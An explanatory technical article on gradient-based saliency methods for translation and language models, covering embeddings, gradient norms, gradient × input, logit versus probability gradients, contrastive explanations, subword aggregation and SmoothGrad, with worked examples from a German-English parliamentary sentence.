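# Gradient-based saliency for sequence models, on source and target tokens

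## Sequence models, token embeddings and gradients

Gradient-based saliency methods estimate how much each part of a neural network's input mattered to one of its outputs. They use the gradient, which measures how strongly the output changes in response to a very small change in the input. In text models, the parts are words or pieces of words, and each gets a numerical score. These scores are often displayed as a heatmap over the sentence.

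Gradient-based saliency comes from image recognition. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) ranked the pixels of a photograph by the derivative of a class score, reasoning that the important pixels are those that need to change least to affect the score most. In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the idea to language, where the basic unit is a word's vector rather than a pixel.

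A translation model has two inputs, the sentence to be translated and the words of the translation it has already produced, whereas an image classifier has only the image. Most early saliency work on translation scored only the words of the original sentence.

### Tokens and embeddings

In *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021) used a sentence of parliamentary debate to study a German-English model: "Herr Kommissar, liebe Kolleginnen und Kollegen! Zunächst herzlichen Dank, Herr Burtone, für Ihren Bericht." The human translation opens with "Commissioner, ladies and gentlemen" and continues "I should like to begin by thanking Mr Burtone for his report". The German sentence is the source, and the English one is the target.

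A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model works on these tokens rather than on words. Ferrando and Costa-jussà used byte pair encoding, which builds the vocabulary by repeatedly merging character sequences that often appear next to each other. Frequent words tend to stay whole, while rare ones are split into several tokens. For example, "Burtone" became "bur", "t" and "one", so the model has to predict the name in three steps.

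The model then looks up each token's row in a table of numbers. This row is the token embedding, and the model learns these values during training. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. The original Transformer used rows of 512 numbers and added a second vector to each row to encode the token's position, since the network would otherwise have no information about word order.

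The same embedding row can enter the computation more than once. "Herr" occurs twice in the German sentence, before "Kommissar" and before "Burtone", and both occurrences use the same row. In *Saliency-driven Word Alignment Interpretation for Neural Machine Translation*, Ding, Xu and Koehn (2019) point out that an implementation must make a separate copy of the embedding for each occurrence. Otherwise, the gradients for the two would merge, making it impossible to tell which "Herr" mattered.

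### One prediction per step, from two inputs

A sequence-to-sequence model assigns a probability to a whole target sequence $y$ given a source sequence $x$, and it does so one token at a time:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x)$$

Here $y_t$ is the target token at step $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is the target prefix, meaning all the target tokens before it. A special marker fills the place of the missing token at the start. If each word and comma counts as one token, the first steps of the example look like this:

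| Step | Target prefix | Token to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | start marker | Commissioner |
| 2 | start marker, "Commissioner" | , |
| 3 | start marker, "Commissioner ," | ladies |
| 4 | start marker, "Commissioner , ladies" | and |
| 5 | start marker, "Commissioner , ladies and" | gentlemen |

The whole German sentence is available at each of these steps. At step 5, the model could predict "gentlemen" from "Kollegen" (male colleagues), which corresponds to it in this form of address. It could also use the English words "ladies and", from which an English speaker could guess "gentlemen" without seeing the German. A method that scores only German tokens cannot show that the model used the English ones.

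An analyst can supply the prefix to a trained model in two ways. In force decoding, the analyst feeds the model a given target text, such as the human translation, and records its predictions. In free decoding, the model continues from its own earlier output, as in ordinary use. The choice determines which token the scores are meant to explain. At step 1, Ferrando and Costa-jussà's model gave the highest probability to "Mr", not "Commissioner". Further on, its top choices were "first would like to start by thanking", without "I". The broken grammar is most likely a product of force decoding, because even where the model ranked "first" above "I", it still received "I" as its next input and so continued with "would".

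Ding and colleagues note that both set-ups have a weakness when researchers compare the scores with human annotations. Under force decoding, researchers may have to explain a word to which the model gave a low probability, and the resulting scores can be noisy. Free decoding avoids this, but the model's own translation has no human annotations, so researchers have to use automatic ones. Even under free decoding, the token may not be the most probable one at its step, because the usual search procedure keeps several candidate translations and chooses among them by overall score.

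### How the Transformer combines source and prefix

The Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues has two stacks of layers, an encoder that processes the source and a decoder that produces the target. Both depend on attention, which builds a new vector for one position as a weighted sum of vectors from other positions. The network computes the weights separately for each input by comparing a "query" vector from the position being built with a "key" vector from each of the others.

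In self-attention, all these vectors come from the same sequence. The encoder's self-attention lets each German token take up information from every other German token, so the vector for the second "Herr" can reflect the name that follows it. The decoder's self-attention does the same for the English tokens, except that a mask blocks every position to the right. Source information enters the decoder only through cross-attention, where the queries come from the decoder, while the keys and the vectors to be summed come from the encoder's output. Many researchers have read the cross-attention weights as an explanation of the translation, with mixed success.

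The decoder's input is the target sequence shifted one place to the right, with the start marker in front. Gao and Cheng (2024) explain in *Transformer in Touch* that this shift keeps the model from simply learning to copy its input to its output. The decoder position that predicts "gentlemen" therefore holds the embedding of "and", so saliency scores for predicting "gentlemen" can fall on "and" and everything before it, but never on "gentlemen" itself.

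The other detail is the residual connection. Each attention block adds its result to the vector that came in, instead of replacing it:

$$\text{output} = \text{LayerNorm}(v + \text{Attention}(v))$$

where LayerNorm rescales the sum to a standard range. In the cross-attention block, $v$ already carries the target prefix, and the attention term brings in the source. The two inputs thus meet in a sum, as Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, set out in detail, and this happens again in every decoder layer. If the attention term is small, the prefix dominates the sum, whatever the attention weights look like. After the last layer, a linear map and a softmax (a function that turns arbitrary scores into probabilities adding up to one) give a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

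Decoder-only models, such as those in the GPT family, keep only the decoder stack (*Transformer models*, 2023), so they have no separate encoder to attend to. The prompt and the output so far form one sequence. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) therefore conditions each new token's probability on the prompt tokens followed by the earlier output tokens.

### Gradients and backpropagation

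A derivative measures local sensitivity, that is, how fast a function's output changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient collects the derivatives for all inputs into one vector. For a small change $\delta$ to the input $v$ of a function $f$,

$$f(v + \delta) \approx f(v) + \nabla f(v) \cdot \delta$$

where $\nabla f(v)$ is the gradient at $v$ and the dot stands for the dot product. A small function from *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) makes this concrete:

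$$f(x_1, x_2) = \ln x_1 + x_1 x_2 - \sin x_2$$

At $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 5$, the output is 11.652. The derivative is 5.5 with respect to $x_1$ and about 1.72 with respect to $x_2$, so at this point the output is roughly three times as sensitive to $x_1$ as to $x_2$. Raising $x_1$ by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.055.

The approximation is accurate only for small changes. If $x_2$ goes from 5 to 8, the derivative predicts a rise of about 5.1, but the true rise is about 4.1. A translation model is far more curved than this function, so its gradient at one sentence may not predict the effect of removing a whole word.

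Backpropagation computes gradients in two passes. The forward pass runs the function and stores every intermediate result. The backward pass starts at the output with a sensitivity of 1 and works towards the inputs, multiplying by the derivative of each elementary operation. If an input affects the output through several routes, their contributions add up. In the example, $x_2$ contributes 2 through the product and about −0.28 through the sine, which gives 1.72. A token such as "ladies" affects the prediction of "gentlemen" through many more routes, across attention blocks, residual connections and layers, and backpropagation adds up the contributions from all of them.

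Gradients are efficient to compute. A source sentence of 20 tokens with 512 numbers each has 10,240 input values. Nudging them one by one would take a separate run of the model for each value, whereas a single backward pass yields all 10,240 derivatives, typically with two to three times the computation needed to evaluate the function. This requires extra memory because the forward pass has to store its intermediate results.

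The same backward pass also computes the gradients for the target prefix, because $P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$ depends on the English embeddings as well as the German ones. Restricting the scores to the source therefore saves almost no computation. Each pass differentiates one chosen number, so separate scores for each of 20 output tokens require 20 backward passes. *ABLE* (2026), a method for comparing large language models by their attribution patterns, uses gradients at the token embeddings partly because it needs only one forward and one backward pass per sample.

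Training also uses a backward pass, but starts it from the loss, a measure of the model's error, and uses the resulting gradients to adjust the weights. For saliency, the weights stay fixed and the pass starts from the prediction itself, as *Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) explains.

Unlike a pixel, which can become slightly brighter, the word "ladies" cannot change by a small amount. It is one entry in a list, and its number in that list is arbitrary, so the next entry may be an unrelated word. This means there is no derivative to take with respect to the word itself. Each of the 512 values in its embedding can change by any amount, so gradients in language models reach back to the embeddings but no further, as *Locally Aggregated Feature Attribution on Natural Language Model Understanding* (2022) states. However, a slightly shifted embedding of "ladies" generally matches no row in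 the embedding table, so the gradient describes the model's response to an input that no text could produce.

### Attribution scores and what makes them good

The gradient at one embedding is a vector of 512 numbers. It can be reduced in several ways to a single attribution score, which estimates how much one input token mattered to one chosen output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) defines the general form as a list $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$ of real numbers, in which $a_i$ estimates the importance of input token $i$ to the model's prediction. Gradients are one way to obtain such a list. Other methods delete or mask tokens and measure the change in the output, or fit a simpler model to the network's behaviour around one input.

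Ding and colleagues framed the problem for translation as finding the source word that contributed most to a given target word. They insisted that the answer should depend on the chosen target word, whether or not it was the model's top choice. Gradients meet this requirement because the backward pass can start from the probability of any target word. At step 1, an analyst can start from "Commissioner" or "Mr", and we would expect "Kommissar" to matter more for the first and "Herr" for the second. However, this formulation leaves out the target prefix, and Ferrando and Costa-jussà objected that analyzing the source embeddings alone may be incomplete. When both inputs are included, the problem is to find which source and prefix tokens led to a given output token.

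Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who see these heatmaps would make better decisions, because the sensible-looking ones accompany the correct answers, but the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

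Plausibility and faithfulness are especially easy to confuse in translation, because human annotations of which words correspond are readily available. A bilingual annotator would probably link "gentlemen" to "Kollegen". If the model relied on "ladies and" instead, faithful scores would give those words the most weight and would look wrong next to the annotation. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should use neither human judgement nor human labels, since both reflect what people think the model should have done.

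They also doubt that any method will be faithful in every case. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so a determined critic can always find inputs where the two differ. They think researchers should ask how faithful a method is, for which models, tasks and kinds of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

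## Turning a gradient into a score for each token

Different ways of reducing a token's gradient to one number can give different tokens the highest score. The scores also depend on which output the analyst differentiates: the probability of "gentlemen", its log probability, its logit, or its margin over another word.

### Three ways to shrink the vector

Simonyan and colleagues and Li and colleagues both based their scores on the first-order Taylor expansion, the linear approximation given by the gradient. If $g$ is the gradient of the chosen output $f$ with respect to one token's embedding $e$, then close to $e$, with all other tokens fixed, $f$ is approximately linear, with the entries of $g$ as its coefficients. Li and colleagues took the absolute value of each coefficient as the contribution of one embedding dimension. Ding and colleagues point out that this assumes a feature whose small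 local changes strongly affect the output also matters for the prediction as a whole.

For an embedding with $d$ dimensions, the usual scores are:

$$\text{norm: } \|g\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k g_k^2} \quad \text{or} \quad \|g\|_1 = \textstyle\sum_k |g_k|$$

$$\text{mean absolute value: } \tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_k |g_k| \qquad\qquad \text{gradient} \times \text{input: } g \cdot e = \textstyle\sum_k g_k e_k$$

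The L2 norm, $\|g\|_2$, is the steepest rate at which the output can rise when the embedding moves a small distance in any direction. The L1 norm, $\|g\|_1$, sums the sensitivities of the individual dimensions. The mean absolute value, which Li and colleagues used for whole words, is the L1 norm divided by $d$, so it ranks the tokens of a sentence in the same order. The L1 and L2 norms can rank tokens differently. For example, a gradient of (0.3, 0.3) has a larger L1 norm than (0.5, 0) but a smaller L2 norm.

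Gradient × input also takes the token's own embedding into account. A two-dimensional example shows how much this can change:

| Token | Gradient | Embedding | L2 norm | Mean absolute value | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.4, −0.2) | (1, 3) | 0.447 | 0.30 | −0.2 |
| B | (0.1, 0.2) | (2, 1) | 0.224 | 0.15 | 0.4 |

Token A has gradient (0.4, −0.2) and embedding (1, 3), and token B has gradient (0.1, 0.2) and embedding (2, 1). The norm and the mean absolute value of the gradient are both twice as large for A as for B. Gradient × input ranks B first, because A scores 0.4 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.2 and B scores 0.1 × 2 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. B would still rank first if the scores were compared by absolute value. The output is very sensitive to A's embedding, but the contributions from the two dimensions have opposite signs and largely cancel. If A's gradient were (0.3, −0.1), they would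 cancel completely and A would score zero, although the gradient's norm would still be 0.316.

How the gradient is reduced to one number also matters in trained models. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (2021) tested saliency methods on text classifiers that had learned to rely on particular words or word pairs, which a good method should rank first. It reports that the choice of reduction can greatly affect the outcome. For the language model BERT, it recommends the L2 norm over more complex methods when a simple combination of tokens could determine the label. It also warns that a method that does well on one model or type of shortcut may do badly on another.

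### Gradient × input from a one-hot vector

Ding and colleagues derived the product of the gradient and the embedding by asking what the text equivalent of a pixel is.

Suppose the embedding table $W$ has one row $W_k$ for each word $k$ in the vocabulary. Looking up the word $s$ is the same as multiplying the table by a one-hot vector $z$, which has a 1 in position $s$ and a 0 everywhere else:

$$e = \sum_k z_k W_k = W_s$$

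The entries of $z$ now play the role of pixels, each giving the "brightness" of one vocabulary word at this position. By the chain rule, the derivative of the output with respect to one entry is

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_k} = g \cdot W_k$$

This gives a derivative for every word in the vocabulary, including words not in the sentence. Ding and colleagues keep only the entry for the actual input word, $g \cdot W_s$, which is gradient × input. They justify this by noting that a pixel value of 0 means black, and a black region can carry information, whereas a 0 in the one-hot vector only means that the input word is some other word. Real systems also never multiply the one-hot vector by the embedding matrix. They look up one row, so the other rows play no part in the computation.

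The derivation gives the score a concrete meaning. Raising $z_s$ from 1 to 1.01 makes the embedding one per cent longer without changing its direction, and the score predicts the effect on the output. Lowering $z_s$ to 0 replaces the embedding with zeros. Ferrando and Costa-jussà reach gradient × input from this side, by setting the reference point of the Taylor expansion to a zero vector:

$$f(e) \approx f(0) + g \cdot e$$

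They then drop $f(0)$ and read the product as an approximation of the output itself. With $f(0)$ kept, the product estimates how much the output would fall if the token's embedding were replaced with zeros. That is a large change for a linear approximation, so the estimate can be far off. For their own scores, Ferrando and Costa-jussà used the norm of the gradient instead of the product.

Ding and colleagues considered their score more principled than the mean absolute value, but its derivation does not make the underlying gradient reliable. In their Transformer experiments, the plain product matched human word alignments much less closely than the mean absolute value did, until they averaged out noise.

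The derivation treats each position separately, so the two occurrences of "Herr" need their own copies of the embedding. Suppose the first "Herr" should score 0.5 and the second −0.4. If they shared an embedding row, their gradients would be added together, both would score 0.1, and both would look unimportant in the heatmap.

Position vectors raise a similar issue. The gradient with respect to a token embedding equals the gradient with respect to the sum of that embedding and its position vector, so the gradient norm is the same for both. Gradient × input differs because multiplying the gradient by the sum adds the position vector's contribution to the score.

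### What the sign adds

A gradient's norm is never negative, so it can show that a token influences a prediction but not in which direction. Gradient × input is positive if slightly scaling up the token's embedding would raise the output and negative if doing so would lower the output.

Ding and colleagues give an example from a convolutional German-English model. The source is "wir glauben nicht, daß wir nur rosinen herauspicken sollten", and the reference translation is "we do not believe that we should cherry-pick", which leaves out "nur" (only). With the mean absolute value, "nur" still received a high score for several English words, including "should". With gradient × input, its score for "should" was strongly negative, which means that "nur" influenced the model but counted against "should".

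Whether the sign is useful depends on the question. Ding and colleagues accept that an unsigned score is enough for analyzing errors, where a word that pushed the model away from the right answer is as interesting as one that pushed it towards a wrong one. But only positive influence counts when finding which source word a target word translates, so their heatmaps set all negative scores to zero. As a result, a reader cannot tell a word that opposed the prediction from one that had no effect.

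Signed scores are not always better. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) compared methods on image classifiers and found that gradient-based methods consistently depended on taking absolute values. The sign of gradient × input also depends on using the zero vector as the reference. Measuring the change from a different embedding could reverse the sign, even with the same gradient.

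### Probability, log-probability or logit

Before the softmax, the model has one raw score for every word in the vocabulary, called a logit. An analyst can differentiate the logit of the target word, its probability, or the logarithm of that probability. Let $\ell_k$ be the logit of word $k$, $p_k$ its probability and $t$ the target word. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), a heatmap method for image classifiers, includes the formula for a gradient that passes through a softmax:

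$$\nabla p_t = p_t \Big( \nabla \ell_t - \sum_k p_k \nabla \ell_k \Big)$$

The gradient of the log-probability is the bracket without the factor $p_t$. Within one prediction, the probability and log-probability gradients therefore rank all tokens identically and give them the same signs. But if the model gives one word a probability of 0.9 and another 0.01, the factor makes the probability gradient's scale 90 times as large for the first, so the second word's row may look blank in a heatmap of the whole translation. This is a particular concern under force decoding, where the reference translation can contain words to which the model gives a low probability.

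The logit gradient is only the first term in the bracket. The second term subtracts the average gradient of all logits, weighted by probability, and this can change the ranking. Take the step at which the model has produced "Commissioner, ladies and" and should continue with "gentlemen". Suppose the vocabulary had only three candidates, with probabilities of 0.7 for "gentlemen", 0.2 for "colleagues" and 0.1 for "friends". The table gives invented gradient × input scores for three input tokens:

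| Input token | Logit of "gentlemen" | Logit of "colleagues" | Logit of "friends" | Log-probability of "gentlemen" | Probability of "gentlemen" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| and | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| ladies | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Kollegen | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

"And" is the most important token when the score is based on the logit of "gentlemen". But it raises all three logits by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which word the model chooses, and its score for the log-probability is zero. "Kollegen" raises the logit of "gentlemen" but raises the logit of "colleagues" more, so its score for the log-probability is slightly negative.

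This exposes a weakness of logit gradients in general. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same arbitrary function of the input to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The logit gradients can therefore take almost any form without affecting the model's predictions. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) adds that this could happen without tampering, because separate training runs may produce equivalent models whose logits behave very differently.

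Probabilities also have a drawback, because the bracket shrinks towards zero as $p_t$ approaches 1. The scores for a very confident prediction can therefore almost vanish, which is a form of saturation. Evidence from images also leaves the choice between logits and probabilities unsettled. In the backdoor benchmark, the performance of gradient-based methods fluctuated between the two, though logits did better at locating the relevant part of the picture.

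Language research varies in which output it differentiates. Ding and colleagues and Ferrando and Costa-jussà differentiate the probability. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* compares its own method with the L1 norm of a log-probability gradient. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025), which relates attribution scores to brain activity in people listening to stories, uses the logit for its gradient methods but the probability when it erases tokens. Scores from these works are not directly comparable, even where the reduction is the same.

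### Asking why one word and not another

The softmax formula already contains a comparison. Rearranging the bracket gives

$$\nabla \log p_t = (1 - p_t)\Big(\nabla \ell_t - \sum_{k \neq t} \frac{p_k}{1 - p_t} \nabla \ell_k\Big)$$

so the gradient of the log-probability compares the target with a weighted average of all its competitors. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025), a replication of work on image classifiers, describes the softmax gradient in the same way, as a weighted contrastive explanation. In a language model, that average can cover tens of thousands of words that differ from the target in grammar, meaning and style.

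A contrastive explanation names a single competitor instead. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) developed the idea for text classifiers, with examples such as why a model labels the subject of a biography a dentist rather than an accountant, or a dentist rather than a surgeon. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended it to language models by differentiating the gap between the predicted word $t$ and an alternative $f$, which they call the foil:

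$$g^{*} = \nabla\big(q_t - q_f\big)$$

Here $q$ is the model's output for a word. The analyst then takes the L1 norm of $g^{*}$ or its dot product with the embedding, as before. The gap is a single number, so one backward pass is enough.

Yin and Neubig give the logit as an example of $q$, though they also speak of a difference between probabilities. The logit has the advantage that the gap between two words' logits equals the gap between their log-probabilities, because the softmax divides by the same total for every word and that total cancels in the subtraction. Anything that raises all logits equally also cancels. In the invented example, "and" scores 0 against any foil. "Kollegen" counts against "gentlemen" when the foil is "colleagues" (1.0 − 1.8 = −0.8) and for it when the foil is "friends" (1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8).

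Yin and Neubig use the input "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary gradient × input usually gives the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word explains why a verb ending in "-ing" follows, but not why the verb is "barking". "Dog" stands out as evidence for "barking" when the foil is "crying", and "stop" does when the foil is "walking".

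#### Tests on grammar

To test the idea, Yin and Neubig used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ in one word, where only one sentence in each pair is grammatical. One example is "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They chose 12 sets of pairs covering five grammatical phenomena and wrote rules to extract the word that determines which sentence is grammatical, here "Katherine". They then measured how high each method ranked that word. The table shows the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 if the word always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second. Erasure, included for comparison, sets a token's embedding to zero and measures the change in the output.

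| Method | GPT-2, ordinary | GPT-2, contrastive | GPT-Neo, ordinary | GPT-Neo, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Gradient × input | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Erasure | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

Random scores reached 0.58 on GPT-2 and 0.59 on GPT-Neo, because the sentences are short and a guess is often close. The contrastive version beat the ordinary one in every row, but ordinary gradients were no better than chance, and contrastive gradient × input only matched chance on GPT-Neo. On another measure, the total score that falls on the deciding word, the contrastive version did worse for gradient × input on GPT-2, with 0.15 against 0.25. Its advantage was clearest when the model gave the grammatical word the higher probability. When the model gave the wrong word the higher probability, neither version was consistently better.

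Averages hide a strong effect of the distance between the deciding word and the prediction. In sentences such as "Katherine can't help herself", where the deciding word is about three tokens back, the contrastive version raised gradient × input on GPT-2 from 0.47 to 0.79. Random scores reached 0.72, so the ordinary version was well below chance. In sentences such as "Phillip was lifting this mouse", where the deciding word, "this", comes right before the prediction, the ordinary version reached 0.98 and the contrastive one only 0.51. Much of that high score probably arises because ordinary gradient × input tends to pick the preceding word regardless of what it is used to explain. The contrastive version's low score is harder to justify, since "this" is the word that calls for "mouse" rather than "mice".

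#### Tests with people

Yin and Neubig also asked ten graduate students in machine learning to predict which of two words GPT-2 would prefer, collecting 4,000 answers. They left out gradient norms because these have no direction. Without an explanation, the students were right 61.4 per cent of the time. Ordinary gradient × input raised this to 64.0 per cent and the contrastive version to 65.6 per cent. Across both gradient × input and erasure, contrast improved accuracy by an estimated 1.5 percentage points in a statistical model that allowed for differences between students and word pairs, a result at the edge of significance (p = 0.05). When GPT-2 preferred the wrong word, which is when a user would most need an explanation, accuracy with contrastive gradient × input was 52.3 per cent, close to chance.

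In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) questioned whether contrast brings explanations closer to human ones. They compared contrastive and ordinary scores from three families of models on four text-classification datasets and collected human annotations for 100 short biographies. The two kinds of score agreed closely with each other and matched the annotations equally well. This counts against a general claim that people explain by contrast, but it is weaker evidence about language models. A language model chooses among far more options than a classifier, so the foil can matter far more. With only two labels, the gradient of the log-probability is already the contrast between them, multiplied by $1 - p_t$, so specifying the foil doesn't change how the tokens rank. Agreement with annotators also measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

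#### Choosing the foil

The same method works for translation models, because the gap has a gradient at both the source embeddings and the prefix embeddings. Yin and Neubig illustrate this with an English-French model translating "You cannot bring your dog here". When they asked why the model chose "votre", the formal "your", without specifying a foil, only English words stood out. With the informal "ton" as the foil, "Vous" and "pouvez" in the French prefix also stood out, and these words had already set the level of formality. Yin and Neubig show five such examples but do not measure how often the pattern holds.

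The foil is easy to name in these examples but often isn't in longer outputs. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found this when it used the method to diagnose mistakes on common benchmarks. For each failed answer, the study looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on course. It also required a logit gap of more than 1 between the two, so the model had to favour the wrong token by at least 2.7 to 1. Only 17 per cent of the failures on GAIA2, a test of AI agents, yielded a usable pair, against about 20 per cent in both instruction following and coding and 41 per cent in mathematics. On three of the four benchmarks, the main obstacle was finding a suitable foil; in coding, it was locating the first wrong token.

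The exact foil may matter less than this suggests. Tan and colleagues tried three other plausible foils for each of 12 failures, and on average 7.5 of the ten tokens with the highest positive scores stayed the same. The sample is small, and plausible foils are likely to resemble each other more than "colleagues" and "friends" do in the invented example.

A good foil also does not correct a poor gradient. Tan and colleagues compared plain gradients with two forms of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method that passes the output value backwards through the network by modified rules. In 60 failures, they masked the highest-ranked input tokens until the model stopped preferring the wrong token. This took an average of 3.7 tokens with plain gradients and 1.7 with the better form of LRP. In one case, the prompt asked for a Japan itinerary in Shakespearean style without commas, but the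 model wrote a comma. With " and" as the foil, plain gradients gave the most weight to words such as "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while LRP highlighted "not allowed" and "commas".

Contrastive scores can also be used to steer a model's behaviour. *GrAInS* (2025) applies them to pairs of preferred and dispreferred outputs, then builds steering vectors from the input tokens with the most positive and most negative scores. A norm could not separate these two groups of tokens because it is never negative.

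### From subwords to words

The scores so far are for tokens, but readers and human annotators usually think in words. The tokenizer splits "Burtone" into "bur", "t" and "one", so the word has three scores. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* (2025) sums the token scores to get a score for each word. An analyst could also take the mean or the maximum, and the choice may change how the words rank.

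Suppose the three pieces of "Burtone" score 0.5, −0.1 and 0.2, and "Herr", a single token, scores 0.3. "Burtone" ranks first by the sum (0.6) and the maximum (0.5), but second by the mean (0.2). If the pieces scored 0.5, −0.4 and 0 instead, the sum would fall to 0.1 and "Burtone" would rank below "Herr". The maximum would still be 0.5, which doesn't show that one piece counted against the prediction.

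For gradient × input, the sum has the best justification. Scaling up all three of the word's embeddings by one per cent changes the output, to a first approximation, by one per cent of their summed scores, so the sum treats the word as one unit. It also preserves the total over the sentence, which the mean and the maximum do not.

Summing norms is more problematic, because norms are never negative and every extra piece adds to the total. Tokenizers mostly split rare words and names, so these would tend to look important just because they have more pieces. Taking the mean removes this advantage but can hide one influential piece among several unimportant ones. One can also join the gradients of the pieces into one long vector and take its L2 norm. Three pieces with a norm of 0.2 each would then score about 0.35, between their mean of 0.2 and their sum of 0.6.

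The word to be predicted can also consist of several tokens. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* scores only the prediction of the first token, or of the second if the first is an empty string. *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution* differentiates a single loss for the whole word. If "Burtone" is split into "bur", "t" and "one", the first approach explains only why the model started with "bur". The log-probability of the whole name is the sum of the log-probabilities of its three tokens, so its gradient also reflects the predictions of "t" and "one", which the model makes with "bur" already in its input.

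## Averaging and integrating gradients

A gradient describes the model at a single point, so it can be zero for a token that the prediction depends on, and it can vary sharply between almost identical inputs. SmoothGrad and integrated gradients both replace the single gradient with an average of many. SmoothGrad averages gradients at points around the input, while integrated gradients averages them along a path from an input that carries no information to the actual input.

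### Saturation and noise

An output is saturated when it no longer responds to small changes in an input that has a large effect overall. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network of one variable:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

ReLU, a common component of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ its gradient is 0, so gradient × input is also 0, even though setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

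Redundant tokens can have the same effect. Suppose $a$ is the evidence for "gentlemen" from "Kollegen", $b$ is the evidence from "ladies and", and the output is $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, either alone would bring the output to its maximum. Both gradients are then 0, so neither the German nor the English would appear to matter in a heatmap.

Gradients can also be noisy. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (*SmoothGrad*, 2017) moved in small steps from a photograph to a slightly altered copy that looked the same to people. The classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated strongly. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, and nothing in ordinary training makes gradients vary smoothly. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the scattered pixels in a noisy heatmap might be central to the decision, in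 which case smoothing would remove true information. For translation, Ding and colleagues concluded that the Transformer is so non-linear that the gradient at one point is almost always a poor guide to a word's overall influence.

### SmoothGrad

For a text model, the algorithm is:

1. Look up the embeddings of all input tokens and choose the output to explain, such as the probability of "gentlemen".
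2. Add a separate random number to every entry of every embedding, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
3. Run the model forward and backward, and record the gradient at each token.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh noise until there are $n$ gradients for each token.
5. Average them:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{s=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_s), \qquad \varepsilon_s \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

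With many samples, $\hat{g}$ approaches the gradient of a blurred version of the model, whose output at $x$ is the average of $f$ over the noisy copies. The random error in $\hat{g}$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many samples. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in their heatmaps beyond 50 samples, and Ding and colleagues used 30 to save time.

The noise scale is harder to choose. Smilkov and colleagues measured $\sigma$ as a share of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values and found that 10 to 20 per cent worked well, though they judged this by eye and the best level varied between images. Ding and colleagues chose 0.15 after tuning on 30 sentences. At 0.05, the noisy copies were too close to the original to add much information, and at 0.3 the highest-scoring source words were almost random. At 0.15, "wir" became the highest-scoring source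 word for "we", though the plain gradient had scored that pair very low. SmoothGrad also greatly reduced the Transformer's alignment errors.

Unlike pixels, embeddings have no fixed range, so a noise level that suits one model may not suit another. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 in each of 512 dimensions moves an embedding by about 3.4 (0.15 × √512). That shift is small relative to embeddings of length 20, but more than three times the length of embeddings of length 1.

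Ding and colleagues treated the one-hot vector as the text equivalent of the pixels, but they added the noise to the embeddings to get more randomness for each word. This also takes less computation, because a noisy one-hot vector would have to be multiplied by the whole embedding table. *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that SmoothGrad's noise pushes some image pixels outside the permitted range. These samples add noise that, by the paper's measure, can make up 12.6 per cent of a heatmap. In text, practically every noisy copy is an input the model would never receive in ordinary use.

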